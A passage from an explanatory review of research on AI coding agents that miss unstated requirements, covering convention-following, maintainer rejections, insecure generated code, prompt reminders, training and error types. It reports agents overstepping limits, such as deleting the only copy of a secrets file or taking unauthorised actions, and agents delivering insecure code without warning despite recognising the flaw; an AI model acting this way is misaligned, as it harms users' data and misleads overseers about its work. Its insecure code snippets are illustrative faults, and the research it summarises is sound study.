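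With no existing functions to copy, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing functions did the opposite, the agents followed them, again in 359 of 360 runs. Zhu and colleagues then varied how many of the files used an alternative style. Three of the files dealt with tasks, like the new function, and three dealt with projects.

| Files that used the alternative style | Runs that adopted it |
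|---|---|
| None | 0 of 360 |
| One of the three task files | 74 of 359 |
| Two of the three task files | 175 of 360 |
| All three task files, no project files | 347 of 360 |
| All three project files, no task files | 13 of 360 |
| All six files | 359 of 360 |

The agents nearly always followed the files closest to the new function rather than conflicting ones elsewhere, often after seeing the conflicting files. In 22 runs, Sonnet 4.6 explicitly discussed the difference in identifiers and then followed the task files. Which file contained an example also mattered. In one test, Sonnet 4.6 followed a single example in the file that lists tasks in 11 of 15 runs, but it never followed two examples in the other task files.

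Several differences help explain why these agents did so much better than those in SWE-RPG. The prompt told them to follow the conventions of the existing code, so the requirement was only partly unstated. The application was tiny, whereas the repositories in SWE-RPG average about 270,000 lines. Zhu and colleagues also scored the finished code, so an agent got credit for copying a convention even if it never mentioned it. When they repeated part of the experiment in four real open-source projects, agents matched the local way of handling errors in all 945 working solutions that could be classified. The agents matched the local response format less consistently, in 355 of 417 solutions.

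Copying existing code works less well when the requirement is in a document or applies somewhere that code does not cover. He et al. tested three small, cheap models on 121 tasks in six Python repositories. The models followed 43% to 52% of the project rules that the requests left out. In one run, Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to a Jinja filter, wrote tests for it and updated the description in the code. All 171 functional checks passed, but the model did not add a changelog entry, which Jinja's contribution guide requires.

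Across stated and omitted rules together, the models met 88% to 96% of the rules about program behaviour but only 25% to 34% of those about accompanying work, such as tests, documentation and changelogs. Behaviour rules are easier to meet by accident because working code often satisfies them, but the models still missed some. For example, tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens for language models, repairs certain invalid characters before encoding. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept this repair where the request mentioned it but left it out of the new function it wrote.

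### What maintainers reject

A project's maintainers, the developers who approve changes, decide whether a patch meets its standards. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches written by AI. All three projects are in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and all the patches in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

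Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%, which METR used as the baseline, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24.2 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

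For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not properly solve the problem, or contained bugs.
- **Breaking other code:** the patch damaged an unrelated part of the program.
- **Code quality:** the patch was too long-winded, for example, or did not follow the project's standards.

Failures of core functionality mostly concern what the issue asked for, so they are not evidence about unstated requirements. Damage to other code breaks an unstated requirement, which the agent can discover by reading the code and running the existing tests. Code quality includes both the project's own standards, which are recorded in its files, and general ones that any competent developer knows, such as avoiding long-winded code. The categories therefore don't give a separate rate for missed project requirements. METR found that GPT-5 was considerably weaker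 on code quality than the Anthropic models, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in this respect.

METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually receive comments and revise their work. The human patches in the study were final versions that had already been accepted. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems. The maintainers also had instructions to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

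In the human baseline, maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, although they rated most of them as nearly ready. Reviewers evidently disagree about some standards, or the standards change, so even a perfect reading of the repository would not guarantee approval. Yu and colleagues also found merged patches that broke the project's own design rules.

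Yu and colleagues collected 1,787 rules from code reviews and linked them to 495 issues. The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every applicable rule on 50.2% of the issues it attempted and broke at least one on 37.2%. Whether a patch passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it followed the rules. However, some of the rules came from the review of the same pull request that fixed the issue. Those comments did not exist when the issue was written, so an agent could have inferred these rules only if older code or discussions also supported them. Agents also broke some rules after the researchers had stated them, so ignorance of the rules does not explain every violation.

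A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, defines good work by what maintainers would merge rather than by old patches. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, published in June 2026 by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks and set criteria for their own projects. Their criteria include keeping to the scope of the task and following the codebase's standards. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a submission scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a "blocker", however well it does on the rest.

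## Security requirements that nobody states

Security supplies the clearest examples of requirements of general practice. People seldom mention it when they ask for software, but nearly all of them want it, and ordinary tests pass whether it is there or not. Suppose that someone asks for a login function and the assistant writes this:

```python
def set_password(user, password):
    user.digest = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()

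def login(user, password):
    return user.digest == hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

An assistant asked for a login function might write one that stores passwords as MD5 hashes. The function accepts the right password and refuses a wrong one, so a test of those two cases will pass. But MD5 is a fast hash (a one-way scrambling of data), so it protects passwords poorly if the database leaks. A competent developer would use a deliberately slow function made for passwords, such as Argon2. Nobody using the login page could tell the difference, so a test would have to inspect the stored value. People rarely write such a test unless they have thought of the requirement.

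### Features that developers once got wrong

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) measured how often agents miss such requirements in real projects. Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and accepting the generated code with little review. The researchers started with over 20,000 fixes for known vulnerabilities in open-source projects and kept those in Python projects that came with new tests. For each fix, they returned the project to its state before the fix and had an agent delete the vulnerable feature. A second agent then wrote a request for that feature, which described what it should do but gave no security guidance. The resulting benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks.

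Each task has an average of 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. Most of the security tests come from the original fix. The old, vulnerable code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed code had to pass both. The researchers also read every security test and rewrote those that only one particular implementation could pass.

They ran three agent programs (SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code), each with four models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro). SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet passed the functional tests most often, on 57.0% of tasks, but it passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable. This share ranged from 59% to 86% for the other combinations and was 76% for all twelve pooled. It resembles the Intent Violation Rate, except that almost any requester would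 want the hidden rules tested here.

One of the vulnerable solutions was for Django's password check. The fixed version does the same amount of work even when an account has no usable password. The agent's version returned immediately in that case, and the difference in response time can reveal which accounts exist. Many competent developers would not think of this, and Django's once missed it too. The original developers had made a mistake in all 186 features, so the benchmark is a sample of features that are easy to get wrong, and its rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

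### Applications already in use

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined finished software instead. They collected 9,041 open-source applications in which an AI agent had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the code. They then randomly sampled 200 of the web applications that were publicly available online. They searched each one for flaws using four combinations of agents and security instructions, and two of the researchers checked every candidate flaw that passed an automatic screening.

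They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities and found at least one in 91% of the applications. They rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. The study had no matching sample of applications written by people, so it does not show that AI-written applications are less secure. Deng and colleagues attributed 658 of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) to what they call hidden security rules, which are necessary for safety but not explicit in the request, such as hashing passwords before storing them.

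Other causes had little to do with inference. In 50 cases the agent left a security task for later, often noting it in a comment, and never returned to it. In 100 cases it weakened a protection while fixing a visible error. The researchers attributed only nine vulnerabilities to insecure instructions from the user, but they could identify such instructions only if the repository preserved them, so more of the 658 vulnerabilities may have come from user instructions.

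### Has the gap narrowed?

Newer models generally write safer code, but much of it is still insecure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared thirteen current models in October 2026 and found that security rises with general capability. On SusVibes, however, the leading agents still wrote working but insecure code on about 40% of tasks, compared with 45% for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. The improvement is probably larger than these numbers suggest, because newer models complete more tasks. If an agent completes 80% of tasks, a 40% rate would mean that half of its working solutions are insecure, compared with 79% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

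Coding assistants do worse on a harder benchmark, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built its 450 tasks in seven languages from 150 real vulnerabilities, favouring ones with long fixes in large projects. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The specifications describe only what the code should do. The last column of the table gives the results when the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code.

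| Model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that was insecure | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% | not tested |

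Models that avoided a vulnerability in one task often introduced it in another. Claude Fable 5 wrote working, secure code at all three sizes for the largest share of vulnerabilities, but that share was only 12%.

How often the models wrote secure code depended heavily on the type of weakness. Without the reminder, the six models together produced working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts on memory safety, where the defence is usually a local check, such as whether an index lies within an array. The rate was 24.3% for path and file handling, which includes the kind of escape Gabor found in the git clone. For information exposure, where code reveals data it should withhold, the rate was 0.7%, or one attempt in 144.

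The lowest rates may reflect the tasks as much as the models. Wu and colleagues point out that the defence often depends on a policy missing from the specification, such as who may perform an action or which data a response may contain. An application should not reveal private data, but which fields are private may be recorded only in the project's documents or known only to its owner, and the agents had no one to ask. The researchers confirmed that each task's original fix passes its tests, but, as with DevIntent's reference solutions, this doesn't show that anyone could have inferred the policy.

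### What a reminder changes

The sentence that Wu and colleagues added asked for an implementation "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities", without naming a weakness or giving advice. It raised the rate of working, secure code by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three of the four models, but by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the other three, the proportion of working code changed by no more than 2.5 points. Their rate of working, secure code reached about 50% for memory safety, path handling and deserialization (turning stored data back into program objects), but stayed close to zero for information exposure.

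Zhao and colleagues had less success, but their standard prompt already included a general reminder about security, so they measured only the effect of further guidance. They tried two kinds of guidance with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In one, they told the agent which type of weakness the task involved, as classified in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software weaknesses. The share of tasks with a working, secure solution rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, or six more tasks out of 186, but the share with a working solution, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 55.4%.

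In the other test, the agent had to choose the relevant classes from a list before writing the code. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose to 14.5%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell to 50.0%. The agent chose an average of 7.2 classes per task, although a task usually involved only one, and still often missed the right one. The drop in working code may be specific to the 2025 model tested, since the much simpler reminder did little harm to newer models.

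Deng and colleagues found that a prompt could help prevent vulnerabilities without mentioning security. They chose 70 vulnerabilities from their sample, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. In the baseline, GPT-5.6 Terra received a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. Each other condition changed one thing, and they ran every condition three times per vulnerability. The table shows how often the same flaw returned.

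| Change from the baseline | All 70 vulnerabilities | The 22 due to hidden security rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Prompt says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Agent has an extra set of security instructions | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% | 36.4% |
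| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% | 24.2% |

Telling the agent that the code was meant for production worked about as well as giving it explicit security instructions. This fits the earlier point that agents have more trouble inferring general practice when the prompt doesn't include what the software is for.

The detailed technical prompt had the opposite effect, apparently because the agent followed the specification more literally and used less judgment. A longer prompt can therefore make an unstated requirement less likely to be met. The exact percentages are uncertain, particularly in the right-hand column, which is based on only 66 runs per condition. In 22% of vulnerability-condition pairs, the flaw returned in some of the three identical runs but not in others.

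Whether a technique seems to improve security also depends on how researchers measure it. Kadam compared published techniques for improving generated code on one model, Gemma 4 31B. The techniques aimed at security often reduced the number of warnings from automatic code scanners, but they increased the share of code that was both working and secure far less often.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

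An agent may write vulnerable code because it never learned the relevant rule, or because it learned the rule but applies it only when prompted. The effect of reminders supports the second explanation for many failures. The words "secure" and "ready for production" don't explain how to store a password, so when adding them to a prompt leads an agent to store one properly, it must already have learned how.

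*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of some of the newest models. In 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, agents had to write a missing piece of code on which memory safety depended. The researchers prepared two versions of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere contained the necessary check and one in which it didn't. The agents received the same request in both.

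All five models wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. It could evidently write the check, but whether it did depended largely on the example it found. Section 3 described how closely agents copy the nearest code when either of two styles would work. Here two unstated requirements conflict, and the same habit leads agents to match the surrounding code even though doing so breaks a rule of general practice.

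Telling the agents to follow the existing style widened the difference to 39–55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or adding a general security reminder, narrowed it to 11–32 points. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every run when the examples were secure, but in 68% of runs when they were not.

In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues had agents write new web applications with unrelated applications in neighbouring folders. The agents didn't need to read these, and insecure neighbours lowered the rate of working, secure code by only 3.4 points on average. Vulnerabilities of the same class as the neighbours' increased most for a few classes, including poorly protected credentials, the flaw in the login function at the start of this section.

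The researchers then asked agents running three of the models whether the vulnerable C and C++ code they had written contained any bugs. GPT-6 Astra identified the specific flaw in 75.8% of cases, GLM-5.3 in 69.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64.2%. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similarly vulnerable code elsewhere in the project about three quarters of the time. They had seldom warned about the flaw before being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned that it might exist at the end of 11.8% of the runs that produced vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

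The agents' ability to find flaws on request shows that they had the knowledge they needed in most cases. They may not have been aware of the flaws while writing, because the question itself suggests that something may be wrong and gives the agent a second chance to think. Deng and colleagues read the records of the 434 runs in which a flaw had returned. In 90 of them (20.7%), the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk before delivering the insecure code, often with a comment or a recommendation in place of a fix.

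Missing knowledge still explains some failures. The agents in Sun and colleagues' study failed to identify about 30% of their own flaws when asked, and the reminder hardly helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the weakest model reintroduced flaws much more often than the middle one, but the strongest did no better than the middle one. Memorized code can be another source of error. In an audit by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 sometimes reproduced a project's original code, including its vulnerability.

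A model that knows a security rule must also recognize that the rule matters for the code at hand. It may know, for example, that file names from users are dangerous without noticing that a particular argument will contain one. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a model increasingly detailed hints. Naming the class of weakness barely improved its code, as Zhao and colleagues had also found. Hints that included specific dangerous inputs and the correct response to them helped considerably more.

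The experiments suggest that strong models know most of the common rules but often fail to apply them unprompted. This is less clear for weaker models, and it doesn't hold where the rule depends on a policy the agent can't discover.

### Training agents to look for the requirement

To see what agents do differently when they write secure code, Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes tasks for which both had produced working code. The smaller model was less than half as likely to plan for the relevant security requirement or test for it, and it wrote code to protect against the weakness less often. It tended to stop once the functional tests passed.

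Much of this difference could reflect the general ability of the two models, and GPT-5.6 Sol itself labelled the behaviour in the records. But the same pattern appeared within GPT-5.6 Sol's 166 working solutions, where the secure ones more often included planning, coding and testing aimed at the weakness in question. However, solutions with any kind of security testing passed the hidden security tests slightly less often than those without.

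The researchers then trained Qwen 3.5 35B in two stages. The first used 1,648 examples of another model's successful work. Most were coding tasks, with or without security guidance, but 95 asked the model to identify the security risks in a request, and 110 asked it to write a test that could distinguish vulnerable code from safe code. For the second stage, they tried two methods. One was reinforcement learning, which gave full reward for working, secure code and half for code that worked but was insecure. The other added guidance from a copy of the model that was given detailed security hints.

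The most informative results come from two benchmarks not used in training and from types of weakness not included in it. For each, the table shows whichever of the two methods did better.

| Benchmark | Stage | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that was insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes (78 tasks) | Before training | 20.5% | 7.7% | 63% |
| SusVibes (78 tasks) | After training with hints | 38.5% | 19.2% | 50% |
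| BaxBench (140 tasks) | Before training | 31.4% | 10.7% | 66% |
| BaxBench (140 tasks) | After reinforcement learning | 39.3% | 17.9% | 55% |

In BaxBench, agents build the server side of web applications. The rate of code that was both working and secure rose by up to 6.9 points across its 392 tasks. On both benchmarks, part of the gain came from the model writing more working code, but a larger share of that working code was also secure. The training did not make the model worse at ordinary programming. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.9% to 65.0% after the first stage.

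Wang and colleagues also report results on the two benchmarks from which they took their training tasks, but these are weaker evidence because the second stage of training appears to have used the same tasks as the evaluation. On one benchmark, which asks for features to be added to existing projects, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 13.3% to 15.3%, and about three quarters of the working solutions were still vulnerable.

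## The errors that follow when an inference fails

Weak security is one of several kinds of error that can follow when an assistant fills a gap in a request wrongly, and one short function can contain most of them. One of Wu's examples is a request for a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token, a string that later proves the user has logged in. This function makes the same five choices as the code Wu describes:

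```python
sessions, failures = {}, Counter()

def authenticate(name, password):
    digest = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
    for user in users:
        if user.name == name and user.digest == digest:
            token = str(uuid.uuid4())
            sessions[token] = name
            return token
    failures[name] += 1
    if failures[name] >= 3:
        raise Exception("login failed")
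```

A test of the stated requirements might check that the right password produces a token and a wrong one doesn't. The login function passes, and its faults appear later. Restarting the program logs everyone out, because the sessions exist only in memory. A stolen token works until the next restart, because tokens never expire. A third wrong password causes a general error that the login page may not be able to handle. Logins slow down as the site grows, because the function checks the accounts one by one. If the database leaks, the MD5 hashes give the passwords little protection.

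Wu's other example, the function that finds two numbers with a given sum, handles no passwords and stores nothing, but it still contains four assumptions. Besides the three described earlier, it assumes that there is only one pair. A typical version looks like this:

```python
def two_sum(numbers, target):
    seen = {}
    for i, n in enumerate(numbers):
        if target - n in seen:
            return [seen[target - n], i]
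        seen[n] = i
    return []
```

For the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and a target of 5, the faster version returns the positions of 2 and 3. A slower version that compares each number with all the later ones would return the positions of 1 and 4. Both answers fit the request, so choosing a version for its speed also determines which answer the user gets.

### How common each kind of assumption is

Wu sorts implicit assumptions into six categories. The table shows how many of the 180 tasks contained at least one assumption in each category, and which categories the two examples belong to.

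| Category | Share of tasks | Authentication | Two-number sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 86% | none listed | none listed |
| Error policy | 81% | General error after three failures | Empty list if no pair; first pair is enough |
| Performance | 76% | Checks accounts one by one | Uses memory to save time |
| Data format | 75% | Token has no signature or expiry | Returns positions |
| Persistence (how data is stored) | 4% | Sessions exist only in memory | none |
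| Security | 3% | MD5 for passwords | none |

These shares count tasks with an assumption, and the share of tasks with an error can be very different. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) classified problems that developers blamed on AI-generated code, drawing on 230 code changes, 453 exchanges with ChatGPT and 20 interviews. Only 4.2% of the problems concerned performance. Most choices about performance probably do no harm, although developers may also overlook slow code until they have a lot of data.

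The shares for persistence and security are low mostly because of the tasks Wu chose. Of the 180 tasks, 150 came from HumanEval and MBPP, whose small functions rarely store data or control access, and none of those tasks contained an assumption about either. Of the 30 tasks Wu wrote specially, about a quarter involved persistence and one in six involved security. A team that builds web applications should expect shares closer to these, or higher.

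Rare errors can also take more time to fix in total than common ones. Suppose that 80% of tasks contain a formatting error that takes ten minutes to fix, and 3% contain a security error that takes 40 hours. The formatting errors then take an average of 8 minutes per task, and the security errors take 72. Developers also tend to notice a wrong format the first time they use the code, whereas weak password storage may stay hidden until someone steals the database.

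### Eight kinds of error

Wu's categories describe decisions made in the code, and the six categories in SWE-RPG describe information an agent lacked. Errors are easier to test for when sorted by how the program goes wrong. Five of Wu's categories each correspond to one kind of error, and persistence mostly corresponds to broken invariants. Two more kinds are useful: wrong choices among ties, which Wu counts under error policy, and changes beyond the request, which rarely arise when the task is to write a new function. The examples below come from an imaginary website for polls.

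Unchecked input is the simplest case:

```python
def percentage(option, poll):
    return 100 * option.votes / poll.total_votes
```

A new poll has no votes, so its first visitor gets an error page, but a stated test passes if its sample poll has votes. What the user sees also depends on the programming language. In JavaScript, the same formula would display "NaN" (not a number) and the program would keep running. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) similarly reports that programs that misread their input often crash in Java and Rust but tend to produce wrong output in C and C++. Tufano and colleagues found 44 instances of unhandled edge cases, many of which needed only a small extra check.

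Output can have the wrong form or order even when every value in it is correct:

```python
def poll_options(poll):
    return sorted(poll.options)
```

One of the code changes that Tufano and colleagues collected fixed an error that the developer blamed on GitHub's assistant Copilot: "Was sorting poll options alphabetically for no reason." With this error, someone who enters "Small, Medium, Large" will see "Large, Medium, Small". A test with the options "Apple" and "Banana" still passes because they are already in alphabetical order.

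The next function does the wrong thing when something fails:

```python
def load_votes(path):
    try:
        return json.loads(path.read_text())
    except (OSError, ValueError):
        return {}
```

If the file is damaged, the site shows a poll with no votes, and saving the next vote may overwrite data that someone could have recovered. Tests that load only a valid file never run the last line.

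An invariant is a condition that should always hold, such as that the number of votes equals the number of voters:

```python
def change_vote(old, new):
    old.votes -= 1
    old.save()
    new.votes += 1
    new.save()
```

If the program stops between the two saves, a vote disappears. The user may never notice, or may find much later that the totals don't add up. A test that changes a vote and then checks both totals passes, because nothing interrupts the program during the test.

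Ties cause trouble when the code has to pick one of several equally good answers:

```python
def winner(votes):
    return max(votes, key=votes.get)
```

If Ana and Ben have five votes each, the code announces whichever of them comes first in the data. A test with a clear winner still passes, so it misses this error. Often only the requester can say what should happen in a tie.

A function can also return the right answer and change something else along the way:

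```python
def top_three(options):
    options.sort(key=lambda o: o.votes, reverse=True)
    return options[:3]
```

The function returns the correct top three options but also reorders the original list, so the voting page may now show the most popular options first. A test that checks only the returned value can't detect this.

Code that scales poorly gives correct results too slowly:

```python
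def repeat_voters(emails):
    return {e for e in emails if emails.count(e) > 1}
```

This function searches the whole list for each address. A test with ten addresses requires 100 comparisons and finishes immediately, but a poll with 100,000 voters requires ten billion comparisons.

Finally, weak security often consists of a missing check:

```python
def close_poll(user, poll):
    poll.open = False
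    poll.save()
```

If a coding assistant writes a feature for closing polls but doesn't infer that it should restrict who can close them, any user can close anyone's poll. A test that closes a poll as its owner still passes, because the owner should be able to close it. The site's users see nothing wrong until someone closes someone else's poll.

Many such errors produce no error message. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 changes to open-source projects that each introduced a defect, which developers repaired after a median of 88 days. In 129 cases, the test for the defect failed because the program gave a wrong result, not because it crashed.

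### Changes beyond the request

An agent can also make unwanted changes to the code or to the computer it works on. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), Zhu, Lim and Kan planted one or two small faults in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. One function could be repaired by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to check and convert inputs. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair.

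The researchers took the working repairs by five leading models and examined the 530 that went furthest beyond what was necessary. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. An extra check can reject input that another part of the program relies on.

These results seem to conflict with Goel and colleagues' finding that agents write about as much unneeded code as developers do. But they studied agents working on whole projects, mostly with newer models, and compared them with real developers' patches. A one-line repair to a short function is a much stricter standard than those patches. They also found that tests made up 61% of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified, and reviewers may welcome extra tests.

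Existing tests often can't detect unwanted edits. In *Edit, But Verify* (2026), Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur audited EDIT-Bench, a benchmark of edits that developers had requested in their daily work. They examined the 39 problems whose tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines, and in 59% of them the tests would not detect a change outside the code the developer had asked to edit. One problem asks for Dropout, a component that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the Dropout components, so a model could add them correctly, alter an unrelated part of the network and still pass. In another problem, 5 of 12 models removed an existing method for printing a table when asked to add one for saving it.

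Changes outside the code can be harder to undo. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a folder that contained temporary files and `.env.old`, the only copy of a set of passwords and keys. Three of the four agents they compared deleted `.env.old`. The task's success check still passed because it tested only whether the temporary files were gone.

In one set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped its limits when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but did so 17.1% of the time without that passage. Across the full benchmark, OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three agents. A later benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found unauthorised actions in 19.5% of harmless tasks, but its scenarios were designed to provoke them,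 so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

### Misread and missed requirements

Some of the errors described above could also occur when the prompt states the requirement. In *Are They All Good?* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two cases by reading the reasoning that models wrote before their code. They asked o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to each complete 230 Python functions and 111 requests for new features in real projects. Of the 1,023 answers, 813 failed the tests.

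The researchers attributed 53.6% of the problems in the reasoning to the request, which either lacked context or was unclear. For example, one prompt asked for the removal of "the trailing" path separator but did not say what to do if there were two. They attributed another 40.1% to the model, as follows:

| Problem attributed to the model | Share of these problems | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|
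| Missed an implicit requirement | 59.7% | about 24% |
| Misread or overlooked an explicit one | 35.8% | about 14% |
| Planned the steps badly | about 4.5% | about 2% |

Missed implicit requirements were thus more common than misread explicit ones, but the line between the two is unclear. In the researchers' example of an implicit requirement, the model did not create a missing folder before writing a file, yet the prompt said to create folders "as needed". The models are also old, so the results are better evidence that both kinds of failure are common than of their current proportions.

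### Four causes of the same error

When the poll site announces Ana as the winner of a tied vote, the result doesn't reveal why. The model may never have considered ties. It may have considered them and decided that the first name would do. It may use `max` out of habit whenever someone asks for a winner. Or it may have meant to report a tie and written a faulty check. Different kinds of evidence point to each cause:

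| Cause | Written reasoning | If the prompt states the requirement | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never considered | Does not mention it | Usually met | A hint to look for problems sometimes helps |
| Considered, chose otherwise | Gives a reason | Usually met | Correcting the reason changes the choice |
| Habitual default | Often does not mention it | Usually met, but a strong habit may persist | The same choice recurs in unrelated tasks |
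| Understood, coded wrongly | Mentions it | Often still missed | The code contains a faulty or partial attempt |

The most useful first step is to state the requirement and run the task again, as Patel and colleagues did on a large scale. One of their tasks comes from Pytest, a tool for running tests. A developer had changed how Pytest recognises virtual environments (folders of installed packages, which it should skip). Nobody had written down that it still had to recognise environments made with conda, a popular package manager. The new method overlooked them, so Pytest started to run tests from the packages inside them.

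Eleven models completed the original tasks in 60.7% of attempts on average, but only 14.8% of attempts also avoided the later defect. When told about the defect, the models fixed it 91.2% of the time, so a lack of coding skill explains few of these failures. But as in SusVibes, the original developers had made a mistake in every task, so the 14.8% doesn't apply to ordinary work.

This comparison can't show whether the models overlooked the problem, dismissed it or followed a habit, since stating the requirement can fix all three. When prompted to think ahead about possible problems, Claude Opus 5 completed the task without the defect 11.3 percentage points more often, which suggests that it had overlooked some of the problems. But such prompts often made models worse at the original task.

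Written reasoning can show that a model did consider the point. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tested a system of several cooperating agents. In one case, the task was to add one option to a function that writes tables. A reviewing agent wrote, "what if the user calls read() separately?" The main agent then added a `read()` method that nobody had requested and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed the hidden tests. The agents had discussed the extra change and chosen to make it, so a reminder to consider more possibilities would probably not have helped.

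A deliberate choice may also rest on a false belief. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the factual claims in 400 reasoning traces from four open-weight models. One agent believed that the code already handled every numbered email field, when it handled only the first two. The researchers traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to false claims. When they corrected such a claim and let the agent continue, it fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases. However, 96.7% of the successful runs also contained a false claim, so finding one does not by itself explain a failure. The models were wrong about existing code more often than about what the task required (13.5% of claims against 5.5%).

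When Zhu, Lim and Kan asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, their measure of excess editing fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. The models could evidently make smaller repairs but didn't do so by default. Excess editing therefore looks like a habit, which fits Goel and colleagues' finding that agents wrote 83% of their unneeded code while writing the fix itself, and that only about 4% was left over from debugging.

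Other habits are harder to change. In *Broken by Default* (2026), older models such as GPT-4o recognised 78.7% of the security flaws when asked to review the code, but an instruction to write secure code improved the results by only 4 percentage points. The instruction had no measurable effect on requests to allocate memory in C. The study suggests that the models learned the unsafe pattern from public C code, most of which lacks the necessary check. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

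Restating a requirement may not help if the model understood it but coded it wrongly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the reasoning was correct in 241 answers, but the code failed in 56 of them (23%, although the paper's text gives 18.5%). Most of these failures came from the feature requests, where 44 of 59 answers with correct reasoning failed. *Decalage* (2026) found a similar gap in small models. Even when the prompt asked for secure code, half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check contained no recognisable check. The researchers searched for typical wording, so they may have missed checks written in unusual ways.

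A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its code. Commercial models also usually hide their full reasoning, which is why Wang, Huang and colleagues used open-weight ones. A team that uses a commercial assistant can still compare the assistant's code across repeated runs, with and without the requirement in the prompt. This can identify many coding failures and strong habits, but it often can't show whether the model never considered a requirement or considered it and set it aside.

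## Finding the requirements nobody wrote down

A team can't write a test for a requirement it hasn't thought of, and tests written by a model often miss it too. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) introduces 40 small Python tasks, each with one open point that sensible programmers might settle in two ways. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests for these tasks, and 42.7% of the sets had no test that would pass for one choice and fail for the other.

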